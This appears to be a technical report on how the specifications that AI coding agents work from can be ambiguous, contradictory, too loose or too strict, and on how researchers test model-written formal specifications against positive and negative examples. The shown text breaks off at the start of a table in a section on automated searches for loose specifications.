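# Checking the specifications that AI coding agents work from

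## What a specification is and how it can be wrong

A software specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be a requirements document, a test suite or a formula in logic. An AI coding agent is a language model that plans a change, writes the code, runs it and revises it with little supervision. When a request is unclear, an agent often picks one interpretation and continues, whereas a programmer can ask what was meant. The finished program therefore depends more on the wording of the specification than it used to.

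*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example of a developer who types "Add photo sharing to my app". The agent must then choose the file formats, the size limit, the permissions and where to store the photos, and the developer may not notice these choices. A fuller request would specify JPEG or PNG files up to 10 MB, a storage location for each user, deletion by the uploader only, and resizing to a maximum of 1024 pixels.

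Spec-driven development turns the fuller request into a standard process. The developer, usually with the agent's help, first writes a specification and saves it as a file. The agent then derives a technical plan from it, splits the plan into tasks and writes the code task by task, referring to the specification throughout. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro guide the developer through these steps. In Piskala's terms, a spec-first team may stop maintaining the specification once the code exists, a spec-anchored team updates it with every change of behaviour, and a spec-as-source team edits only the specification and regenerates the code from it. The closer a team gets to spec-as-source, the less reason anyone has to read the code, and the more directly a mistake in the specification ends up in the product.

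### From plain language to logic

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. That plain-language request is the whole specification, and it can be read in two ways. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading gives [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps a single copy of each number, and the other gives [1, 3, 4], which drops the repeated number entirely.

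A test specifies the correct output for a single input, such as [1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], and leaves other inputs open. An executable assertion covers more because it is a condition in ordinary code that the computer evaluates on every run. Lahiri's assertion for the second reading requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input be in the result. This is far more exact than the English sentence, but it constrains neither the order of the result nor the number of copies, so it still accepts [4, 3, 1, 1], which is presumably not what an author who wanted [1, 3, 4] intended.

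A logical contract specifies a program's behavior in a language built for proof, such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust programs. Its main parts are preconditions, which must hold for the inputs before the program runs, and postconditions, which must hold for the result afterwards. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract on every possible input. It usually relies on an SMT solver, a program that tries to determine whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together but doesn't always reach an answer.

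Some software, such as a database or a network protocol, has no single input and output, so its specification may be a system model, which describes the states the whole system can be in and the steps between them. TLA+ is a notation for such models. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a collection of TLA+ models paired with plain-language descriptions, uses a program called TLC to check models. TLC visits every reachable state, but only for fixed values of constants such as the number of servers.

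### Verification and validation

Verification compares the code with the specification. Validation compares the specification with the intent, meaning the behaviour its author wants, whether or not anybody has written it down. (Usage varies. Piskala's workflow ends with a "validate" phase that compares the code with the specification, which is verification in the sense used here.)

A computer can do much of the verification because both of the things to compare exist in writing. Validation compares a specification with the user's intent, which is not written down. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a specification as the set of input–output pairs it allows, so a formula is correct when it allows exactly the pairs that the user intends. A solver can compare two formulas in this way, but it cannot compare a formula with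 the intent, because only the user knows which pairs the intent allows. Writing the intent down for the solver would not help, because the result would be another specification that could also be wrong.

Lahiri makes the same point by saying that a specification has no oracle other than the user, meaning that only the user can decide whether a given behaviour is correct. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues report finding ten specification bugs in six verified systems. They conclude that developers can only ever make a best effort to match a specification to their intent.

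A proof can therefore succeed but establish little. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a proof of something narrower than the author requested passes every check. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives an example. In separate attempts, Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a weak, a strong and a correct postcondition for the same method, and the verifier accepted the code against all three. Only tests exposed the weak and strong postconditions as wrong.

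Some faults in a specification can be identified without knowing what its author intended. For example, two requirements that no program can satisfy together are a fault whatever the author had in mind. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a checking step in which software looks for defects that would count as defects in any specification, and the author chooses between the possible repairs. Sometimes the author has never considered the case and has to decide then what the intent is.

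### Kinds of fault

Kiro's makers work through a requirement for deleting a property from an online platform. One of its five acceptance criteria requires the platform to remove the record once the owner confirms. Another requires the platform to keep the record for audits and only hide it from users.

A statement is ambiguous if it has more than one plausible reading. "Remove the record", taken alone, could mean erasing it or hiding it. A contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all hold. If "remove" means erase, these two criteria contradict each other, since nobody can audit a record that is gone. A gap is a situation that the specification does not cover. None of the five criteria covers a property that has active leases, or one that does not exist.

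A specification that reads well can also be wrong. It is too loose if it accepts some behaviour the author does not want, too strict if it rejects some behaviour the author does want, and it can be both at once. It is clear but wrong if it has one reading, no contradictions and no gaps, but still describes something other than what the author wants. Piskala's limit of 10 MB per photo would be an example if the app's users turned out to be photographers with 40 MB files, and rereading the text would not reveal the mistake.

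These types overlap. Write $S$ for the set of behaviours the specification allows and $I$ for the set the author intends. "Too loose" means that $S$ contains something outside $I$, and "too strict" means that $I$ contains something outside $S$. A contradiction between requirements is the extreme case of strictness, because no behaviour satisfies them all in the situation where they clash. A gap, read literally, is the extreme case of looseness, because any behaviour is allowed. A clear but wrong specification must also be too loose or too strict somewhere, but it has its own label because nothing in the text hints at the error. Ambiguity is different because the text does not determine a single set $S$, so whoever implements it picks one from several.

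### The sorting example

Goldweber and colleagues illustrate looseness and strictness with a method that sorts a list of integers in ascending order. Many newcomers to verification, they write, would give it this postcondition and stop there:

```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |out| - 1 ==> out[i] <= out[i+1]
```

Here `|out|` is the length of the output, and the line requires that no element be larger than the next one. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the correct output [1, 2, 6, 7] meets this condition, but so do [1, 42, 100] and the empty list, which has no neighbouring elements that could be out of order. A program that always returns an empty list therefore passes verification. The condition is too loose because it doesn't relate the output to the input.

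One way to bring the input in is to require that the output equal it:

```
ensures out == input
```

Now the output must be in order and also identical to the input. If the input happens to be sorted already, this works. For [1, 6, 7, 2] no output satisfies both lines, because the sorted list differs from the input and the input is not sorted. A correct sorting program cannot pass, so the specification is too strict. The addition that works compares the contents of the two lists and ignores their order:

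```
ensures multiset(out) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. If the specification used ordinary sets, which ignore repeated elements, it would accept [1, 2] as the sorted form of [2, 1, 2].

| Output for the input [1, 6, 7, 2] | In order | In order, and equal to the input | In order, with the same elements and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
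| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 42, 100] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 6, 7, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2, 6, 7] | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The last column is right for an author who wants ascending order with duplicates kept. It would be clear but wrong for an author who wanted a ranking from highest to lowest.

The proof fails under the strict version, so the developer searches the code, the proof and eventually the specification for the cause. Nobody has a reason to search under the loose version, because the proof succeeds.

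A precondition that is too strict can let a wrong program pass, and one that is too loose can make a correct program fail, the reverse of a postcondition. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. A precondition that demands strictly increasing values is too strict because it excludes valid inputs such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A program could then handle repeated values wrongly and still pass. A precondition that checks only the length of the list is too loose because it allows unsorted lists such as [3, 2, 3]. A correct binary search, which depends on sorted input, may then fail the proof. Language models make such mistakes regularly. Agarwal and colleagues had six models write preconditions and postconditions for 581 programming problems, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced specifications that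 passed all the tests for 77.8% of them.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers often use the terms "soundness" and "completeness" to discuss looseness and strictness, but they disagree about which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Dai and colleagues use the terms the other way round, so a sound specification accepts no invalid behaviour and a complete one accepts all the behaviour the user intends. "The output is in order" is therefore sound but incomplete in Lahiri's terms, and complete but unsound in Dai's.

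Neither usage is a mistake. Lahiri's concerns whether the specification's rejections are justified, much as one might ask whether an alarm was justified, and Dai's concerns whether its acceptances are. Agarwal and colleagues follow Dai's usage. *SpecRL* (2026) follows Lahiri's, but compares the specification with what an existing program does rather than with what an author wants. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) uses its own terms.

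| Source | Word for "not too strict" | Word for "not too loose" |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri, *SpecRL* | sound | complete |
| Dai and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues | complete | sound |
| *CodeSpecBench* | correct | complete |

In writing about plain-language requirements, "incomplete" usually means that the text has a gap, which adds to the confusion. The rest of this report therefore uses "too loose" and "too strict" instead of "sound" and "complete".

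### What faulty text does to the code

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, says that errors turn up at least as often in specifications as in code, but it gives no count. Researchers have measured what happens once a specification contains a fault.

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took two standard sets of small Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974). They had GPT-4 rewrite each description in three flawed versions: one incomplete, one ambiguous and one contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewrites. They judged 85% of them natural and found the intended flaw in 93%, and the team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote code from the original and the flawed descriptions: GPT-4, and a smaller and a larger model from each of the CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Qwen2.5 families. The team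 ran the benchmarks' original tests on the code, and the table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model's first program passed every test.

| Model and task set | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |

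Larbi and colleagues summarise the drop in performance as 20–40%, a figure that Kiro's makers repeat. That figure is too low for contradictory descriptions on HumanEval, where the seven models lost 33.5 to 77.5 percentage points.

On HumanEval, at least 95% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error under every kind of description. But the share of tasks where the program ran and gave wrong answers rose from 24.4% with the original text to 53.7% with incomplete text, 64.6% with ambiguous text and 89% with contradictory text. A developer who only checked that the program starts would have noticed very little. The models were also poor at spotting the flaws. When Larbi and colleagues asked them to sort 300 clear and 300 flawed descriptions, the best result was 0.47 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing.

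Several descriptions in the contradictory column change the type of the result. One requires the function that measures the length of a string to return text instead of a number. A model that follows the new wording will fail the old tests, so part of the collapse in scores comes from models following the description, not misunderstanding it. Some of the ambiguous versions are oddly worded (upper-case letters "stand tall" and lower-case letters "crouch"), and many flawed versions lack the original's worked examples, which probably lowers accuracy by itself. I put more weight on the incomplete column because its flaw is closest to what people do every day.

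All seven models are now old, and newer ones may well guess better. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. Their tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, so the results apply to code generation only by analogy. For each task, they collected 20 requirements that a developer might plausibly have, such as a warning about the weather in travel advice. They wrote prompts that stated ten of these and checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B against all 20.

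The models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. Still, in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, which in software would be the edge cases. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. With the same prompts, outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version.

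Stating every requirement is the obvious remedy, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. A few of the requirements conflicted, but many of those that models met less often had no obvious conflict, and Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. The title of an exploratory study, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), suggests that leaving out detail can also help when models write code.

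## Testing a formal specification on examples of right and wrong behaviour

The table of sorted lists in the previous section pairs one input with an output that the author wants and three that the author does not want, and shows which of these pairs each of three specifications accepts. Researchers test specifications the same way on a larger scale. They collect inputs with right outputs, called positive tests, and check that the specification accepts every pair. Then they alter the outputs to make them wrong, which produces negative tests, and count how many of these the specification rejects.

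### The two measures

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, gives a formula for each half of the procedure. Let $\varphi(x, y)$ be a postcondition on the input $x$ and the output $y$, and let $T$ be a set of tests, each consisting of an input $i$ and a right output $o$. The specification passes the positive tests if the following holds for every pair in $T$:

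$$\{\text{true}\}\;\; x := i;\; y := o \;\;\{\varphi(x, y)\}$$

This notation is a Hoare triple. It means that if the condition on the left holds before the small program in the middle runs, the condition on the right holds afterwards. "True" always holds, so the triple only requires that $\varphi$ be true of $i$ and $o$. If $\varphi$ is false for a correct output, the specification is too strict.

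For looseness, let $T_1$ be the set of altered pairs $(i, o')$, where $o'$ differs from $o$, and let $T_2$ be the pairs in $T_1$ for which the triple does not hold. The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects:

$$\frac{|T_2|}{|T_1|}$$

In the sorting example, the condition "in order" accepts the right output but rejects only one of the three wrong ones, so it scores 1/3. The version that also compares the contents of the two lists scores 1.

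Both measures are needed. A specification that accepts everything passes every positive test but scores 0 on the altered outputs. Lahiri computes the score only for specifications that have passed all the positive tests, because one that rejects everything would score 1 despite failing every positive test.

Neither formula involves the program being specified. A postcondition relates an input to an output, and a test supplies both, so an author can run the tests before anyone has written the code. Proving existing code against the specification is a poor substitute, because the proof also succeeds for a specification that accepts everything. The proof can also fail for reasons unrelated to the specification, such as a missing intermediate step.

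Earlier work did rely on an implementation. In 2024, Endres and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama turn plain-language descriptions into postconditions written as ordinary assertions. To measure looseness, they had a language model write buggy versions of a reference program and counted how many each postcondition caught. GPT-4 did substantially better than the other two on both looseness and strictness. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that the older tool Daikon had missed. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the two measures are still used. Altering outputs instead of programs has since removed the need for a reference program.

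### The "common elements" example

Lahiri tried the measures on a collection of Dafny specifications that Misu and colleagues had assembled, mostly by prompting GPT-4. Misu and colleagues kept a specification if the verifier could prove GPT-4's program against it, and then labelled it by hand as wrong, weak or strong. One task was to find the elements that two lists, `a` and `b`, have in common. GPT-4 wrote two postconditions. One forbids duplicates in the result, and the other relates the result to the two lists:

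```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

This line requires every element of the result to occur in both lists. The reviewers labelled the specification strong.

One of the tests uses the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The specification correctly accepts [4, 5], and it rejects the altered output [6] because 6 is not in the second list. But it also accepts [4] and [5], and its score is only 0.6. The arrow `==>` works in one direction, so the specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists but allows the result to leave out common elements. It even accepts the empty list, as the loose condition did in the sorting example.

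Replacing the one-way arrow with a two-way one closes the gap:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

| Output for [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 4] | accepts | accepts |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping one element or inserting a random one, so it would not have produced the empty list from [4, 5]. But dropping the 5 gives [4], which exposes the same gap.

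The tool found at least two more specifications that the reviewers had wrongly labelled strong. One, for finding the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be no smaller than any of the differences, so a result of a million would usually satisfy it. The other, for removing the elements of one list from another, had the same one-way implication as the common-elements specification. Otherwise the scores mostly agreed with the labels. Nearly all the specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66, and the weak ones scored below it.

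### Conditions that a computer cannot simply run

A computer can test an ordinary assertion by running it. The line that begins `forall x` is different because `x` ranges over all integers, and no loop can try them all. Lahiri gives the problem to the verifier instead. The tool keeps the method's signature and postconditions, discards its body, and writes a new body that fixes the inputs and returns the output to be tested:

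```
method SharedElements(a: array<int>, b: array<int>)
  returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures ...   // the specification under test
{
  // extra lines here fix a to [3, 4, 5, 6] and b to [5, 7, 4, 10]
  result := [4, 5];
}
```

If the verifier proves that this trivial program meets the specification, the specification accepts the output. This testing is symbolic because the verifier analyses the condition as a formula and never runs it.

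Lahiri treats a failed proof on an altered output as a rejection, although a verifier can also fail to prove something true. The verifier has already proved the specification for all the right outputs, and the new problem differs only in one concrete value, so Lahiri conjectures that the verifier should be able to prove the new statement too if it is true. Where the conjecture fails, Lahiri's method counts an altered output as rejected even though the specification accepts it, which makes the specification look better than it is.

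For some specifications, the verifier cannot prove that even correct outputs satisfy them. To prove that 97 is prime, for example, it has to consider every possible divisor up to 96, and solvers do not usually enumerate cases in this way. A recursive function that counts the true values in a list causes a similar problem, because Dafny unfolds recursive definitions only a limited number of times. At the time of writing, Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Many of the others failed because of its crude parser, and the rest because of proofs like these.

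Agarwal and colleagues combine symbolic testing with running the specification. For each test, their evaluator uses Verus to try to prove first that the specification accepts the test, and then that it rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the test. The translation turns a condition on every position in a list into a loop over the positions, and turns mathematical sequences, sets and multisets into ordinary data structures.

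The translation needs a lower and an upper bound for every variable that follows a "for all" or "there exists". GPT-4's `forall x` would not qualify, but it is easy to rewrite it to require that the element at each position of the result occurs in both lists, and that each element of `a` that also occurs in `b` occurs in the result. The restriction does not seem to exclude many problems, since for at least 86% of the tasks in the benchmark, some model wrote a specification that the evaluator could handle and that passed every test. Verus could often settle tests of preconditions by proof, while tests of postconditions more often had to run as code.

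### How often model-written specifications fail

Agarwal and colleagues took their 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The tests for each problem form four groups: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs.

Valid inputs and right outputs are easy to obtain because Codeforces publishes its official tests. Agarwal and colleagues took most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs from "hacks", in which a contestant proposes an input intended to break another contestant's program that has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the input becomes a test that the precondition should reject. If the input is valid, Codeforces runs the program on it and checks the answer, which becomes a test that the postcondition should accept if the answer is right and reject if it is wrong. The average task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid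 inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

The agents had $2.50 and 75 minutes for each task. They could run Verus, read its documentation and check their drafts against three sample tests, all positive. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test in all four groups. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, first on the positive tests alone and then on all the tests.

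| Model | Positive tests only | All tests | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4 | 77.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6 | 57.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7 | 51.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8 | 24.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1 | 25.5 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 3.3 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scores only 6 points below Gemini on positive tests alone, but the negative tests widen the gap to 20 points. About a quarter of the Codex specifications that passed every positive test failed at least one negative test. The agents could not have found these failures with their own samples, which were all positive tests and so could not detect a specification that is too loose.

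The three open-weight models scored low partly because many of their specifications did not compile or used features that the evaluator could not translate. This matters less for Codex. Of its 245 failed specifications, 54 did not compile, and the other 191 gave a wrong verdict on at least one test.

Codex's errors were often small. One problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs with no common divisor greater than 1. Codex's postcondition checked only that the two numbers in a pair were not both even, so it accepted the pair (3, 6). Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. Codex checked that the sticks formed a rectangle but not that the ratio was the smallest possible. In a third problem, both Codex and Gemini omitted from the precondition the guarantee that all but one of the given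 rectangles share a point. Without that guarantee, a correct program may be impossible to prove correct.

Misunderstanding the problem explains few of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks where Codex's specification had failed and they could test a program fairly. Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, or 82%. Writing a program that finds one right answer is evidently easier for the model than specifying what makes any answer right.

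Codex's results on individual tasks also varied between runs. In three runs over all the tasks, it solved 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%. It solved 75.6% of the tasks at least once but only 34.8% every time. Generating several specifications and keeping one that passes the tests would therefore help a great deal, but only for someone who already has good tests.

Contest problems are an easy case in one respect, because they are stated far more exactly than an ordinary request to an agent. Even so, the best model failed on about 10% of the easiest problems. Newer models may do better, since all six models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

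### When a failed proof proves nothing

Symbolic tests are hard to interpret when the prover is weak, as a study of specifications in Rocq demonstrates. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is a proof assistant: it checks proofs, but a person or a language model has to write most of them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval tasks. (This is a different group from the one behind *What Prompts Don't Say*.) Their evaluation framework, COINS, passes the specifications through four filters:

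1. The specification must compile.
2. A language model must prove that the specification accepts the first positive test.
3. The model must prove the same for all the positive tests, of which there are 756 per task on average.
4. For ten negative tests per task, the model must not be able to prove that the specification accepts the wrong output.

The negative tests come from small changes to the reference program, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Whenever the changed program gives a different output from the original, the input and the changed program's output form a negative test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs in the main comparison because it did best in a trial on specifications written by people. The table shows how many of the 164 specifications remained after each filter.

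| Model | Compiles | First positive test | All positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Only 28% of the best model's specifications passed, but this probably understates how many were correct. Yang and colleagues also wrote a specification for every task themselves and had experts in formal verification review them, and only 50 of those 164 passed. It is unlikely that 70% of carefully reviewed specifications are faulty. More probably, the prover failed to find proofs that exist. It had three attempts per proof, and a single failure among hundreds of positive tests was enough to reject a specification. If each proof succeeded independently 99.9% of the time,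 a correct specification with 756 tests would still fail more than half the time.

Yang and colleagues accept this, and treat a failed proof as inconclusive. Their counts are better read as the number of specifications that provably accept all the right outputs than as the number that are correct. But some of the eliminated specifications were certainly wrong. One task asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled, but it required every position of the chosen string in the list to be no greater than every position of a longest string. For the list ["a", "a"], this requires 1 to be no greater than 0, so the specification is too strict to accept any output.

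The negative tests did not lower the score of any of the six models, whereas they lowered Codex's by 19 points in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large and varied set of positive tests constrains a specification, and that simple programs leave little room for a loose one. The first reason is doubtful, because a specification that accepts everything passes any number of positive tests.

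Two features of the design seem more likely to matter. First, the prover judges whether it can prove that the specification accepts the wrong output, and if it judges that it can't, the specification passes that test. A loose specification therefore survives whenever the prover misjudges it or fails to find the proof. Second, the models saw the reference program when they wrote the specifications. A specification that recomputes the answer and requires the output to equal it accepts exactly one output per input, so it is rarely loose, and it is comparatively easy to prove on concrete cases. Recursive definitions that Rocq can execute appear in 34% to 44% of the specifications by the three strongest models. When Yang and colleagues removed such definitions from their own specifications, the prover's success rate dropped markedly. The surviving specifications may therefore include many that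 restate the program, and these would also repeat any bugs in it.

### Repairing a specification with its failed tests

A failed test can also guide a correction, especially if it shows which part of the specification to change. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which is built around this idea. The system writes specifications in Lean, another proof assistant, and uses a language model for most of the steps.

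The model first splits the plain-language description into single requirements. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements might be that the list is not empty, that no other element occurs more often than the result, and that ties are decided by a certain rule. The model then writes positive and negative tests for each requirement, and the system records which requirement each test belongs to. Next, the model drafts the specification, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible, and Lean's automation tries to prove or disprove each test. If Lean can do neither, a language model judges the test. If the draft accepts the answer 2 for the list [1, 2], for example, although the tie rule excludes it, the system uses its record to link the failed test to the tie rule and asks the model to change only that clause. Once all the tests pass, the model writes new ones designed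 to break the specification, and if any succeed, the model repairs the specification again.

Ye and colleagues scored the results on VERINA, a benchmark with its own tests, which VeriSpecGen never had access to. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 59.0% with a single attempt to 86.6% with the full system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 50.7% to 72.0%, and that of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, from 36.7% to 68.5%. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved only from 15.8% to 23.0%.

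The full system gets up to 25 rounds of revision, so a comparison with a single attempt favours it. Ye and colleagues also tested simpler systems with the same number of rounds, on one strong model and one weaker one.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revision by the model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision after failed tests, not linked to requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
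| VeriSpecGen without the final attempts to break the specification | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

For Opus, tests without links to requirements were barely better than rereading the draft. With the same tests, the weaker model scored 8 points lower than it did with a single attempt. Ye and colleagues think that failed tests confuse a weaker model when nothing connects them to a requirement. Splitting the description into parts and linking the tests to them raised the same model's score to 48.9%, so these steps contributed much more than the tests alone.

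The repair histories were also useful for training. Ye and colleagues ran VeriSpecGen on about 12,000 other programming problems and collected the intermediate steps from the 6,842 runs that succeeded. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on these steps, excluding test writing, raised its single-attempt score from 14.7% to 30.3%. Training it only on the finished specifications lowered the score to 9.5%.

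### How good the examples have to be

All these results depend on the tests, and a specification can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong on cases they don't cover. For example, if the words "or the list has more than a billion elements" were added to the correct sorting specification, it would accept any output for lists that long, and no test of a practical size would reveal the error.

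Agarwal and colleagues calculated their average scores using smaller random selections of each group's tests. The scores fell steeply over the first few tests and changed little after 25 to 50 per group. So a moderate number of tests finds most of the faults that such tests can find, but this result is no evidence about faults that need a different kind of test.

The kind of alteration matters at least as much as how many there are. Lahiri's tool flips true and false, adds or subtracts a random number between 1 and 10, changes or appends one character, or drops or inserts one list element. Such changes can fail to expose a weak specification. In the pairing problem, a right output for the numbers 3 to 6 is (3, 4) and (5, 6). Changing any one number either takes it out of the range or creates a duplicate, and Codex's specification rejects both. It also rejects a missing or extra pair. It would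 therefore get a perfect score on alterations of this type, although it accepts (4, 5) and (3, 6), which is wrong because 3 and 6 have the common divisor 3. That wrong answer came from a contestant's program. Like a typical real mistake, and unlike most random changes, it has the right form and contains only plausible numbers. Lahiri also says that the alterations should resemble errors that people and AI systems actually make.

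Random alteration can also turn one right answer into another. In the common-elements example, [5, 4] is as good as [4, 5]. A tool that reordered the list and counted the result as wrong would mark down the two-way specification for correctly accepting it and favour one that required a single order. Lahiri considered a stricter test, which would require the specification to determine the output completely, and rejected it partly for this reason. Scoring the fraction of altered outputs rejected reduces the problem, but a score of 0.8 may mean either that the specification is loose or that a fifth of the altered outputs were right. COINS has the same weakness in principle, because it counts every departure from the reference program's output as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it because Codeforces has a checker for each problem that accepts any valid answer. Few developers of ordinary software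 have such a checker, and writing one amounts to writing the specification.

Tests can also be wrong. Three of the specifications that failed Lahiri's positive tests were correct. The collection's builders had made mistakes when copying the tests into Dafny, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25.

A language model can do much of the work of writing good tests. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, studied this for Alloy, a language for describing structures such as the people, courses and grades in a university. A test in Alloy is a small but complete example of such a structure, which is laborious to write by hand. Cunha and Macedo gave GPT-5 a plain-language requirement and the list of things and relations in the model, but no specification, and asked for positive and negative examples. They then checked whether the examples exposed wrong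 specifications that students had written over several years of teaching. These are natural errors, and each of the university model's 15 requirements has an average of 137 distinct wrong versions. They conclude that GPT-5 is already quite effective at writing valid tests and that its tests detect many of the wrong specifications.

They also show how a plausible pair of tests can miss the most common error. The requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5's positive test has one student enrolled in one course, and its negative test has a professor, who is not a student, enrolled in two. Many students taking the course instead wrote that no professor is enrolled in anything, which passes both tests. But a person in this model can be both a professor and a student, or neither, so their version wrongly excludes a professor who is also a student and wrongly admits an enrolled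 person who is neither. A test of either case would have exposed the error.

A harder problem is that a model that writes both the tests and the specification can make the same mistake in both. In the university model, the requirement that a professor cannot teach colleagues has 312 distinct wrong versions, more than any other requirement. Many students took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. If a model adopts the students' reading, its tests and specification will agree, but both will be wrong. VeriSpecGen has this risk because a language model writes the requirements, the test inputs and the program that supplies the right outputs. Its high scores show that the risk is tolerable on VERINA's clearly described problems, but not whether it is tolerable when a request is vague.

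Independent tests can reveal that a specification misreads an ambiguous request. One task in Lahiri's collection was to remove duplicates from a list. GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each number, but the tests that came with the task required removing every number that appeared more than once, so the specification failed. If GPT-4 had also written the tests, they would probably have followed the same reading as the specification, which would then have passed. The person who wrote the request could correct the misreading by rejecting one of those tests, giving the model information it could not have worked out from the request.

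## Searching for wrong behaviour that a specification still allows

A test can expose a loose specification only if it contains a wrong output that the specification accepts. An author who overlooked a case when writing the specification may overlook it again when writing the tests. A computer can instead search for these wrong outputs, or for signs that they exist. Researchers have built four kinds of search, which differ in what must already exist for them to run.

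| Search | What it needs | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | The specification | Inputs or outputs that no postcondition mentions |
| Mutation of the specification | The specification, the code and a finished proof | A stricter specification that the code still satisfies |
| Mutation of the code | The specification, code that verifies and an automatic verifier | A changed program that still verifies |
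| Property-based testing | The specification and some inputs with right outputs | A different output that the specification also accepts |

All four mainly detect looseness, since a postcondition that is too strict usually shows up as a failed proof.

### Outputs that nothing constrains

The cheapest search only reads the specification. IronSpec, the tool with which Goldweber and colleagues found ten bugs in six verified systems, includes a sanity checker for Dafny methods. The checker is about 300 lines long. It goes through a method's postconditions, notes which inputs and outputs they mention, and never calls the verifier. It raises a flag in four situations:

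| Severity | Situation |
|---|---|
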